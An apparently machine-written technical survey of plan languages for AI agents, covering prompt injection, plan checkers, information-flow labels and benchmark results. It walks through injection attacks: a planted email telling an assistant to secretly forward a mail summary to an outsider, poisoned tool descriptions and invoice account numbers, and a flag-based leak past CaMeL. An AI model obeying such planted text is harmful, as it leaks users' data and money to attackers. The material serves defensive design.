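# Expressiveness and Checkability in Languages for AI Agent Plans

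## How a written plan separates deciding from acting

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as sending an email, changing a booking or moving money. In most agents, the model decides on one action at a time. In others, the model first writes out the whole course of action as a *plan*, and a separate program examines it before anything happens. Plans can be written in many notations, including plain English, numbered steps, flowcharts and full programming languages. The notation determines which tasks the model can describe (its *expressiveness*) and how much another program can establish about the plan in advance. Plans in a language with few constructions are easy to check, but such a language leaves out much that people want from an agent, while a checker can establish little about plans in a language that allows anything.

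### Tool calls, one at a time

An agent acts through *tool calls*. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's arguments and their types. To learn the weather in Paris, the model outputs a short structured request that names the weather tool and gives Paris as the location. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary application code runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating the cycle until the model gives an answer instead of another request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for its own models.

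*ReAct* (2022) described the pattern behind this loop, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Each decision can draw on everything the agent has read so far, which makes such agents adaptable but also easy to hijack, since strangers may have written some of that text.

### Prompt injection, and why the order of events matters

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives an example with two harmless tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. A user asks for a summary of her inbox, where one message says that, for legal compliance, the assistant must send the summary to an outside address and not mention doing so. The model complies, and the attacker receives the summary before the user does. Meijer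 attributes the problem to the lack of separation between instructions and data, and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem by keeping commands and field values strictly separate, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

When an agent plans first, the model writes its plan from the user's request before any tool has returned anything, so tool results cannot change the list of steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) states the principle as planning in a trusted state and then keeping the plan immutable. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate it with the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls, the first to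 read today's calendar and the second to write an email to John Doe's address. A poisoned calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email, because the body comes from the calendar.

So the protection covers which actions happen but not the values inside them. It also doesn't cover the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it plans. Meijer shows how a malicious description of the mail-fetching tool could include a request for copies of every summary. A plan influenced by that request is bad from the outset, and only examining the plan itself would catch the problem.

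### Proposer, checker, executor

Systems that plan before acting divide the work among three roles: a *proposer*, the model, writes the plan; a *checker* accepts or rejects it; and an *executor* carries it out. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a strict version, in which one call to the model yields a complete plan in a small *domain-specific language* (a language made for a single purpose). The checker first tests the plan's form and then traces where its data would go. If both tests pass, a deterministic interpreter runs the steps and cannot add, remove or reorder any. A failure at any stage ends the request, and the proposer gets no second attempt.

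In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice on both points. Their checker returns a diagnosis of each fault, and the proposer has a fixed number of tries to repair the plan. Their executor is another language model, which receives the plan as a flowchart of remaining steps. It may depart from the plan, so a monitor examines every call before it takes effect.

When a model executes the plan, injected text again reaches something that can act on it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an agent whose plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email and summarise it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. No step of the plan fetches anything, but the number still leaks if the monitor allows the call. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that it suffices to withdraw every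 tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restore it. The attacker then learns nothing from the contents and order of the agent's messages beyond what the plan itself would have disclosed. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Under this defence, an agent that must send a reply after reading the email can no longer do so.

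Dongol's definition of security also depends on a written plan. It compares the agent with a hypothetical twin that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text, and it counts a disclosure as a leak only if the twin would not make it. An agent that chooses each call as it goes has no plan for the twin to run, so Dongol excludes such agents from the theory.

### Two benchmarks

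Many of the measurements in this field come from two test suites. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office, Slack, travel and banking environments with 97 user tasks, and pairs the tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) now puts the number of cases at over 900. *Utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and *attack success* is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code determines both by inspecting the environment afterwards. Most of the tasks are short, with an average of three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026).

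*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can serve a customer while following a company's written policy, in retail, airline and telecom support. A second model plays the customer, who in the telecom tasks also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Scoring depends largely on the final state of the databases. A successor, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, appeared in March 2026. It added tests of document search and voice, and corrected the older tasks.

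AgentDojo gives some idea of how much early commitment achieves by itself. Girrens and Wang ran their system on it with the data-tracing check switched off, which left the fixed plan as the main defence, and attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs. This rate is very low, but AgentDojo's attackers plant instructions, which a fixed plan ignores. The result is much weaker evidence of how well a fixed plan stops attackers who plant false values without instructions.

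### What it means to check a plan

A *static check* examines the plan before the agent acts. A *runtime check* examines each action as it comes up, when the actual values are known. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, adds a third kind of check, made after the action, which helps auditors but cannot prevent the action. It also notes that a static check needs the complete plan, while a runtime check can follow an agent that improvises but cannot examine actions the agent has not yet generated.

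When a runtime check blocks a call, the agent is left halfway through a task, with its earlier actions already done. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, in which a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. In most settings, though, the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and without a violation, because they tended to find another unsafe route. As Dantas and colleagues point out, this is a single study, and it may not generalise. Static checks can't use values known only at runtime, so most practical designs use both static and runtime checks. Meijer compares this to Java, which verifies much about a program before running it but still tests at runtime whether each array index is in range.

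A check is *sound* for some property if it never accepts a plan that violates the property. *Program Analysis*, a set of course slides, similarly states that any program a sound analysis accepts as safe is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every plan is sound. It therefore also matters how often a checker makes a *false rejection*, which is the refusal of a plan that would have satisfied the property. False rejections arise mostly because a static check must allow for every way a plan could unfold. The checker of Girrens and Wang, for instance, examines both branches of every condition, so it rejects a plan with a forbidden payment in one branch even if the day's data would never have led there.

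Soundness also affects whether a proposer should see the reasons a checker rejects its plan. Girrens and Wang withhold them so that nobody can rework an unsafe plan until it passes. If the check is sound and the rules are right, this is a minor concern, because a plan that passes on the fifth attempt is as safe as one that passes on the first. The concern is more serious when the rules have gaps, since repeated attempts may find one.

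### One task in five variants

A single office chore is enough to compare the languages. An assistant has tools that list invoices, read an invoice and pay a sum into an account. The user may ask it to:

- (a) pay one named invoice;
- (b) pay that invoice only if it is under $500;
- (c) pay every unpaid invoice;
- (d) keep paying unpaid invoices until the next payment would exceed a $2,000 budget;
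- (e) pay an invoice into the account number printed on it.

In (a) to (d), the account number comes from the user's own list of payees. Variant (b) adds a decision that depends on an amount unknown at planning time. Variant (c) needs a loop of unknown length, and (d) needs a loop that tracks what it has spent. Variant (e) is as simple in structure as (a), but a value that an outsider wrote determines where the money goes. Girrens and Wang use a nearly identical case, an Acme invoice carrying an attacker's account number, and remark that the payment goes wrong even when the sequence of actions is right.

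A checker could try to establish any of the following about such a plan, running roughly from weak properties to strong ones.

| Property | A plan that fails it |
|---|---|
| Well-formedness | A step uses an invoice that no earlier step has fetched |
| Correct argument types | The plan gives the payment tool the words "five hundred" where it takes a number |
| Permitted tools | The plan deletes an invoice, though the user allowed only reading and paying |
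| Order of actions | The plan pays before it has confirmed that the invoice is still unpaid |
| Information flow | An account number from an outsider's document reaches the payment tool |
| Termination | The plan keeps fetching the list of invoices and never stops |
| Achieving the user's goal | The plan pays last month's Acme invoice when the user meant this month's |

The checks at the top of the table are routine. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes every call conform to its tool's schema. A conforming call can still make no sense. OpenAI's own example is a light switch with separate "on" and "off" arguments, both of which a model could set to true. Checking permitted tools means comparing the calls in the plan with a list. Checking order takes more work, because the checker has to consider every path through the plan. For example, He and colleagues formalise an airline rule that before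 any cancellation, the agent must check that no flight on the same reservation has already flown. For information flow, the checker must follow each value from the step that produced it to every step that uses it. Termination is trivial to check for a plan without loops, but undecidable in general for programs in a full programming language. The ranking is therefore loose, since a plan of three fixed steps certainly stops but may still leak data.

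The user's goal differs from the rest because somebody has to state it formally before a program can check it. In Meijer's example, a user asks for foo.txt and bar.txt to be deleted. If the formal goal requires only that neither file exists afterwards, a plan that deletes every text file satisfies it, and the checker is right to accept that plan. The goal must also require that all other files remain. Meijer and colleagues score obedience to the rules, which they call *conformance*, separately from completion of the task, which they call *utility*. A score based on the final state of a database could not measure both, because a cancellation leaves the database in the same state whether or not the required check was made.

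### Three ways to lose an ability

Moving from free improvisation to checked plans costs an agent some of what it could do, and the cost has three distinct sources.

Sometimes the language cannot express the behaviour. The plan language of Girrens and Wang has conditions and loops but no arithmetic, and it discards values set inside a loop when the loop ends. A plan therefore cannot keep a running total, so the language has no direct way to write variant (d). The proposer could have the plan give the whole list to a model at runtime and ask which invoices fit the budget, but then the checker could not inspect the sum.

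Sometimes the policy forbids behaviour that the language can express. Variant (e), which reads the invoice, extracts the account number and pays, is easy to write in the same language. The checker rejects it if the invoice tool counts as an untrusted source and the payment tool requires trusted input, whether or not the invoice is genuine. By the definition above, this is not a false rejection, because the plan breaks the flow rule, but a user with a genuine invoice to pay will consider it one. AgentDojo's banking suite includes such a request, to pay the bill in a named file.

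Sometimes the language and the policy both allow a behaviour, but the model cannot reliably write a plan for it. It may leave out a required field or refer to a variable that does not exist.

The AgentDojo results of Girrens and Wang give a rough idea of how large these losses are. Without attacks, their agent completed 53.0% of tasks with the information-flow check off and 29.0% with it on. When the check was on, it stopped about 53% of runs, and about 37% reached execution. The remaining tenth stopped for some other reason, as did about a fifth of runs with the check off. The only other gate in that configuration tests the plan's form, so the model had presumably written these plans badly. The model was GPT-5.4-nano, which is small, and a stronger one would probably have fewer plans stopped for this reason. Losses from the language itself do not show up as stopped runs, because a model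 that cannot write the plan it needs tends to write a different one, which passes the checks, runs and fails the task. Many of the runs that did execute failed, and the published figures do not show whether the model planned poorly or the language could not express a good plan.

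## Free-text plans: what can be checked in ordinary language

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the codebase, describes its intended changes in prose, and waits for the developer's approval. Prose puts no limit on what a plan can describe. A step can be "ask the supplier if anything on the invoice looks odd", which leaves the judgement until the executor reads the invoice. Nobody has to write a formal interface for the step, since an executor that can use a browser or an email account will find some way to do it. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) argue in *RunAgent* that an interpreter of prose can handle exceptions and changed priorities that arise partway through a task, while rigid code cannot.

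All five invoice variants are easy to write this way. Here are two of them:

- (b) Open the Acme invoice. If it is under $500, pay it.
- (e) Open the Acme invoice and pay the amount due into the account shown.

Plan (b) doesn't specify what to do if Acme has sent two invoices, or whether the executor should stop or ask the user if the invoice is over the limit. "Under $500" could refer to the total before tax, the total after tax, or the balance after a part payment. The plan also doesn't name an account. The user has a list of payees in mind, but an executor could use the account number printed on the invoice, which would follow (b) as written but have the same effect as (e). In (e), "the account shown" is unclear if the invoice has a customer account number next to the bank details, or a line announcing that the bank details have changed.

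A careful writer could close any of these gaps. But in a formal language, a payment with no account is an error of form that a program can detect, whereas prose has no such errors. So there are three ways to check a prose plan: a person can read it, a second model can judge it, or a model can translate it into something a program can check.

### Approval by a person

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, each with a plan written by GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Three plans were good and three had faults. Among the roughly half of participants who could read the plans but not edit them, the share who trusted a plan ranged from 81% to 97% across the good plans and from 79% to 97% across the faulty ones.

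Some of that trust was reasonable, because one of the faulty plans still led to the right result in about three-quarters of runs. The clearest failure was the currency plan, which put two exchanges into one step, although a tutorial had explained that the executor performs only one action per step. The plan failed every time it ran unedited, yet at least 80% of readers trusted it. Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on this task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made the three good plans slightly worse.

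People seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue". Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving single actions takes dozens, which is probably the best argument for having people review plans. However, a rejection doesn't always mean that the user found a fault, since a developer may reject a good plan because she prefers another approach.

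For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans. Six skimmed them, limited the time they spent or approved them with little or no review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it. Relying on later inspection or reversal is sensible for code but does not help with a payment. Closer reading would not always have revealed the problem. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a dependency ruled out by a network constraint, which was documented only deep in another team's wiki.

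Several groups have tried to draw reviewers' attention to what a plan assumes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Some plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Reviewers who first had to identify an assumption behind a step overlooked fewer errors than those who had to imagine a step failing, but not significantly fewer than those who got no prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, reviewers who identified assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who got no prompt, so it is doubtful that the prompt helps.

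Better displays have had similarly mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that states a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, then tested it with 12 people checking finished runs. The participants found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and were more confident than before when they missed one. Felder and colleagues' tool labels each assumption in a plan with the evidence for it. In a trial with 16 developers, it led them to comment more on what the software should do and how to test it. They also felt more in control, though reviewing took longer. The trial did not measure whether they caught more faults.

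There may be a limit to how much any display can help people check a plan, because a plan that has not run yet cannot visibly fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found that 36 people overseeing a coding agent readily noticed bad code when something visibly failed, but often missed silent defects while feeling confident.

### Judgement by a second model

Unlike the testers, a model does not tire. In the same experiment, Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and also requiring the testers' approval would have stopped only six more. For whole plans, Dantas and colleagues report that model judges reach up to 90% recall (the share of faults flagged) and up to 100% precision (the share of flags that are correct). They also report that 96.5% of plans settle within three rounds of criticism and revision.

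In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) took 100 sequences of actions that people had performed in household tasks. A judge model flagged steps that were unnecessary, contradictory or missing, and a planner model revised the sequence. No single judge achieved both the highest recall and the highest precision. o4-mini had the highest recall, 90%, with 80% precision. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found only 62% to 68% of the faults. Gemini 2.5 was the best all-round judge, with up to 89% recall and 99% precision. A sequence counted as "settled" when the judge flagged nothing more, but it could still be incorrect. Most of the faults were wasteful rather than dangerous, such as picking up a remote control while cooking.

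None of this makes a judge sound, and a higher score wouldn't either, because recall is an average over a sample of faults. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each fault, it will miss at least one in about 41% of plans with five faults. Nobody can predict which faults it will miss, and an attacker can search for them. Hariharan and colleagues cite research in which simple trigger phrases inflated judges' scores. Dantas and colleagues add that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked for a critique. Revision makes this problem worse because the faults that remain are the ones the judge cannot detect.

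### Translation into a formal model

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, use a model only as a translator and leave the verdict to a conventional program. The translator turns the plan into a *Kripke structure*, a graph of the situations that the plan can lead to. Formally it is K = (S, S₀, R, L), where S is a finite set of states, S₀ contains the states in which execution can begin, R contains the permitted moves from one state to the next, and L lists the facts that are true in each state. Applied to plan (b), the translation would go like this:

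1. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, here *under_500* and *paid*.
2. The starting situation fixes the initial values. *Paid* starts as false, while *under_500* can be either, since nobody knows the amount yet.
3. Each action becomes a conditional update. Paying sets *paid* to true, provided *under_500* is true.
4. A variable called *stage* counts through the steps, so that they happen in order.

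The translator also writes the goal in *linear temporal logic*, which adds notions of time to ordinary logic. F(p) means that p is true at some point along a path, and G(p) that it is true at every point. Ramani and colleagues write goals in the form F(goal). A program called NuSMV then searches for a path that breaks the formula φ. One of its methods is to pick a path length k and build the formula

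ψₖ = Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ)

which is true only of a path that starts correctly, makes only permitted moves and violates φ. A solver either finds such a path or establishes that there is none of that length.

For plan (b), F(paid) fails, and the counterexample is the path on which the invoice is too large. The user's condition is better expressed as G(paid → under_500), which holds on every path. This static check covers both outcomes even though the amount is unknown. But *under_500* is only a name, and the translation leaves out both the question about tax and the account.

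Ramani and colleagues tested their method on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. Each problem describes the objects, the available actions, the goal and a proposed plan. They simplified the original task, which includes explaining why a plan fails, to deciding whether the plan is valid. They gave the translator one worked example and compared the results with asking the same model directly whether the plan was valid. Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepted.

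| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The accuracy, precision and recall figures leave out plans without a verdict, which makes the translation method look better than it is. Even so, both models did better when they judged the plans directly, without translating them, and GPT-5 took a third of the time. So on this test, accuracy is no reason to translate. The advantage of translating is that someone can inspect the formal model and the counterexample.

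The guarantee also covers only the translated plan, and some of GPT-5's translations passed NuSMV without fully reflecting the original plan's intended meaning. The same model writes the goal formula, and translating rules introduces its own errors, so one misreading could affect both the plan and the goal and go unnoticed. PlanBench is a favourable case because its problems state what each action requires and changes, which office plans written in prose rarely do.

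### RunAgent: prose with a few keywords

Srivastava and colleagues leave the steps in prose and formalise only the order in which they run. In their system, RunAgent, a plan is a numbered list with keywords for conditions (IF), jumps (GOTO) and repetition over a list (FORALL). They added FORALL because models often skip items when they should process a whole list. Skipped items would be a problem in variant (c), which requires paying every unpaid invoice.

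Before execution, RunAgent uses a model to derive a list of constraints from the task and its data, each covering a single requirement. For each step, one model call decides whether an available tool fits. If none does, another chooses between generating Python code, which suits calculation, and having a model answer directly, which suits language. The plan's author can override the choice with a prefix. After the step, RunAgent selects the relevant constraints, uses one model to assess whether the output violates any of them and why, and uses a second to turn that reasoning into a verdict. If the output violates a constraint, RunAgent tries the step again. When the attempts run out, a fallback model performs the step with no further checks.

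Srivastava and colleagues ran everything on GPT-4o, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores. On calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o alone solved 58.3%, but only 46.9% when it had to follow a written plan. RunAgent solved 81.1% with the same kind of plan, and 75.4% with constraint checking switched off. Most of the gain came from executing one step at a time, and the checks added about six points. On three sets of university mathematics problems, RunAgent beat GPT-4o by 7 to 12 points. On trip planning, RunAgent solved 14.7% and GPT-4o 3.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% without RunAgent.

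Each of these problems has an answer to find, and a bad attempt does no damage. RunAgent checks a step's output after performing the step, so in the invoice task the money would already have left the account, and a second attempt might pay the invoice again. The keywords also specify less than they appear to. IF marks a branch in plan (b), but a model still determines whether the invoice counts as under $500.

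### When the executor interprets the text

Approving a prose plan doesn't guarantee what the executor will do. Felder and colleagues interviewed practitioners, one of whom had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code. They also cite Liu and colleagues' study of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents frequently departed from the plans they had been told to follow.

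Some properties remain checkable because they don't depend on how anyone reads the plan. If the executor has no tool for deleting invoices, it cannot delete one through its tools, regardless of the plan's wording. A cap on the number of calls guarantees that the run ends. Argument types and the order of actions can still be checked, but at runtime on each call, as the monitor in Soteria does.

Information flow is harder to check because the executor reads the payee list and the invoice into the same context. When it calls the payment tool, a monitor has access to the account number but not its source. The monitor can block payments to accounts that are not on the payee list. This rule is enough to protect variant (b), but it also blocks (e) whenever the printed account is not on the list. A checker can determine the number's source before the run only if the plan names each value and identifies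 the step that produces it.

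## Fixed-step languages: checking where data goes

In a fixed-step language, each step calls one tool, gives the result a name, and refers to earlier results only by name. Meijer has the model write such plans in JSON, a text format for structured data. When a user asks for a summary of her mail, the plan has three steps:

1. Call the mail-fetching tool and name the result *emails_fetched*.
2. Call the summarising tool on *emails_fetched* and name the result *email_summary*.
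3. Return *email_summary* to the user.

Before any tool runs, arrows drawn from the step that produces each name to the steps that use it show everywhere the data can go. Meijer's examples have no branches or loops, so each plan has only one route through it.

Checking the plan then means searching the map for a forbidden path. Meijer's example policy names a *source* (the fetched mail), a *sink* (the body of an outgoing email) and a condition on the sink (the recipient is outside the company's domain). Suppose a malicious tool description has caused the model to add a step that emails the summary to a stranger. The checker traces the fetched mail through the summary into the body of the email, finds an outside address in the recipient field, and rejects the plan. Meijer suggests doing the search with CodeQL or SemGrep, which programmers already use to find similar leaks in ordinary code.

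This check works only if the plan contains the recipient's address. If the address comes from an earlier step, such as a contact lookup, the checker has nothing to compare with the company's domain, so it must either reject the plan or leave the comparison until runtime. The rule also blocks a user who wants to send the summary to her outside accountant. And it covers just one source and one sink, so an organisation with twenty of each might need hundreds of rules. Attaching labels to the data scales better and also handles branches and loops.

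### Six kinds of step

SPA, the system of Girrens and Wang, uses labels. Its plans are also JSON, and every step is one of six kinds.

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | Loads a result saved during an earlier request |
| Tool | Calls one tool and names the result |
| Model | Gives chosen values and an instruction to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and must answer in a declared format |
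| Display | Shows values to the user |
| Condition | Makes one comparison and runs one of two branches |
| Loop | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

Only tool steps can affect the outside world. An argument can be a literal (a fixed value written in the plan), a variable, a field of a variable, or a list or record built from these. The language has no text templates, arithmetic or user-defined functions, and its conditions have no "and" or "or".

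Some of these bans help the checker more than others. A template such as "Pay {{invoice.account}}" puts a reference inside text, where the checker would have to look for it. Without templates, text never contains references. A user-defined function could contain tool calls whose arguments depend on where the plan calls the function, so the checker would have to analyse the function again for each use or summarise its behaviour. Without functions, every tool call appears in the plan with its arguments beside it. Without an "and" operator, a plan has to nest one condition inside another, so a step's position shows which decisions it depends on. A plan also can't give a name a new value partway along a route, so the checker doesn't have to work out which assignment came last.

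The ban on arithmetic is harder to justify on these grounds. A sum depends on the numbers added, so a checker only has to combine their labels. Denning and Denning did this for a small programming language in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977). The flow analysis doesn't require leaving out arithmetic, though doing so probably helps with Girrens and Wang's other goal of a language that models can write reliably.

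SPA's interpreter doesn't check whether arguments have the types a tool requires until it calls the tool, although this check is fairly simple. A plan that gives the payment tool the words "five hundred" can therefore pass every static check and then fail, perhaps after earlier steps have already taken effect.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Each value carries a label with two parts, one for secrecy and one for trust. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which data is either public or confidential, and either trusted or untrusted. SPA lets whoever deploys the agent define more levels.

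When a value depends on several others, it takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them:

(s₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), min(t₁, t₂))

So one confidential ingredient makes the result confidential, and one untrusted ingredient makes it untrusted. (If two levels are not directly comparable, the rule uses the least level above both for secrecy, and the greatest level below both for trust.)

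The checker goes through the plan in order and computes a label for each step from the values x₁ to xₙ that the step uses:

L = context ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The *context* starts as the label of the user's request. Literals carry the request's label too, because the model wrote them before reading any tool results.

The deployer gives each tool *f* a maximum secrecy for its inputs, S_in(f), a minimum trust for its inputs, T_in(f), and a baseline label for its output, out(f). The checker allows a call if

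secrecy(L) ≤ S_in(f) and trust(L) ≥ T_in(f)

and labels the result L ⊔ out(f). The baseline is necessary because a web search returns strangers' text even when the query came from the user. If a call fails the test, the checker rejects the whole plan. Displays are more lenient, and the system replaces a forbidden item with a redaction marker and shows the rest.

The output of a model step takes the label L, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Otherwise a plan could make any text trusted by having a model repeat it.

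SPA requires all of a tool's arguments to meet the same requirement, so its policies are less flexible than Meijer's in one respect. Unless the deployer supplies a separate tool for internal mail, SPA cannot allow confidential text in emails to colleagues while forbidding it in emails to outsiders.

### When a decision carries information

Denning and Denning distinguish *explicit flows*, in which a program copies a value or computes with it, from *implicit flows*, in which a value determines whether a step runs. In their example, a program sets y to 1 and then sets it to 0 if x is 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x, though no step copies x into y.

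An agent that emails "hello" to a stranger only when the user's balance exceeds $10,000 reveals something about the balance, even though the message contains nothing secret. Untrusted data creates a similar problem. If an outsider's document determines whether a payment goes through, the outsider has some control over the payment, even if the user supplied every argument.

SPA handles this by adding the condition's label to the context of both branches. For a loop, it adds the collection's label to the context of the body, because the collection determines how many times the body runs.

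Runtime tracking can miss implicit flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such a gap in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python and an interpreter tracks where each value came from. Their attack can be written with two flags, *tmp* and *rich*, that both start as true:

1. If the balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
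2. If *tmp* is still true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is still true, send an email to the attacker.

If the balance is high, the assignment in step 2 never runs, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as depending on the balance, and the email goes out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, has the same gap. A static check avoids it by examining the assignment whether or not it will run. Nobody can write this attack in SPA, because a plan cannot change the value of *rich*.

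SPA still leaves a narrower channel open, because its interpreter abandons a plan when a tool fails. If a confidential value causes a failure inside a branch, later steps don't run, and someone waiting for a later public message learns something from its absence. SPA's checker misses this because it restores the outer context label after a branch or loop. *Pifthon* (2021), an analyser for a conventional programming language, never lowers its context label, partly to catch information revealed by whether a loop ends. Most systems allow leaks of this kind, as does Garby and colleagues' security proof. Girrens and Wang give no comparable proof for SPA.

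### The invoice task under these rules

Suppose the tool that lists invoices reads the user's own register, which holds amounts she entered and account numbers from her payee list, so its output is trusted. The tool that reads an invoice returns the supplier's document, which is untrusted. The payment tool accepts confidential data but requires trusted inputs, so only trust matters here.

Variant (b), paying an invoice only if it is under $500, might look like this in simplified notation:

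```
tool       read_invoice(id: "A-1042")  -> invoice
condition  invoice.total lt 500
  true:    tool  pay(account: "GB29...", amount: invoice.total)
  false:   display  "Over the limit, not paid"
```

The checker labels both *invoice* and *invoice.total* untrusted, so the payment fails the test. Replacing the amount with a figure from the user's request would not help, because the payment would still be inside a branch that depends on *invoice.total*, so its context would be untrusted. If the plan takes the total from the register instead, everything that affects the payment is trusted and the checker accepts the payment.

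| Variant | Where the data comes from | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | Supplier's document | Rejected | The document determines both the amount and whether to pay |
| (b) | User's register | Accepted | Every value is trusted |
| (c) | Loop over the register | Accepted | The list and the values in it are trusted |
| (c) | Loop over invoices found in the mailbox | Rejected | Outsiders can add items to the list |
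| (e) | Account number in the supplier's document | Rejected | The extracted number is as untrusted as the document |

In the mailbox version of (c), which pays every unpaid invoice, the checker would reject even a payment of a fixed sum to a fixed account, because anyone who can email the user could add another pass through the loop and so cause another payment.

For (e), which pays into the account printed on the invoice, a planner might first test whether the printed number is on the payee list. The checker still rejects the plan, because a comparison doesn't change the number's label. The planner could instead compare the printed number with each known account and pay the matching one, written as a literal. The checker rejects this plan too, because each payment is inside a branch that depends on an untrusted value. Both plans could only pay someone the user already pays, but the supplier's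 document would still determine which payee that was. Many users would be happy to accept that risk.

### Why one pass over a loop is enough

In an ordinary program, one iteration of a loop can set a value that the next iteration uses. For example, a loop might pay into the account stored in *target* and then set *target* to the account number printed on the current invoice. The first payment goes to an account the user chose, but the second goes to the account printed on the first invoice. A checker that went through the loop body only once would find the first payment, which is trusted, and miss the second.

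Hunt and Sands (2006), in *On Flow-Sensitive Security Types*, deal with this by repeating the analysis. If Γ is the set of labels before the loop, and body(Γ) is the set after one pass through the body, the checker computes

Γ₀ = Γ, Γᵢ₊₁ = body(Γᵢ) ⊔ Γ

until nothing changes. In the example, *target* is trusted in Γ₀ and untrusted in Γ₁, so the second pass exposes the bad payment. The process must end, because labels only move in one direction and there are finitely many of them.

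SPA needs only one pass. Its validator requires every variable used in a loop body to come from outside the loop or from an earlier step in the same iteration, so no step can use what a previous iteration stored. A second pass would start from the same labels as the first and reach the same result.

A fixed-step language can't compute the running total that variant (d) needs for its $2,000 budget, so the plan has to leave the sum to the quarantined model or to a tool that a developer has written to return the invoices that fit. The flow checker checks only labels, so it accepts the plan when the register is trusted, even if the model or the tool gets the total wrong and the agent overspends.

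The check could have stayed simple without this restriction. Denning and Denning's checker handles a loop with a running sum in a single pass, because the programmer declares every variable's label in advance. The checker only has to confirm that the sum's declared label allows what goes into it. A model could write such declarations too, and a wrong one would lead to a rejection or an overcautious label, not a leak. Repeating the analysis, as Hunt and Sands do, would also work and would take very little time on a plan of a few dozen steps.

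### State that tools keep

The ban on carrying variables over also doesn't stop tools from storing data. A loop could save an account number to a notes file in one iteration and read it back in the next. SPA's checker labels the returned data using the note-reading tool's baseline, whatever the file contains. If that baseline is "trusted" and the note-writing tool accepts untrusted text, an attacker's untrusted account number is labeled trusted when the loop reads it back.

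Avoiding this takes a condition on every pair of tools that share storage. If w writes to the store and r reads from it, the deployer's settings must satisfy

S_in(w) ≤ S_out(r) and T_in(w) ≥ T_out(r)

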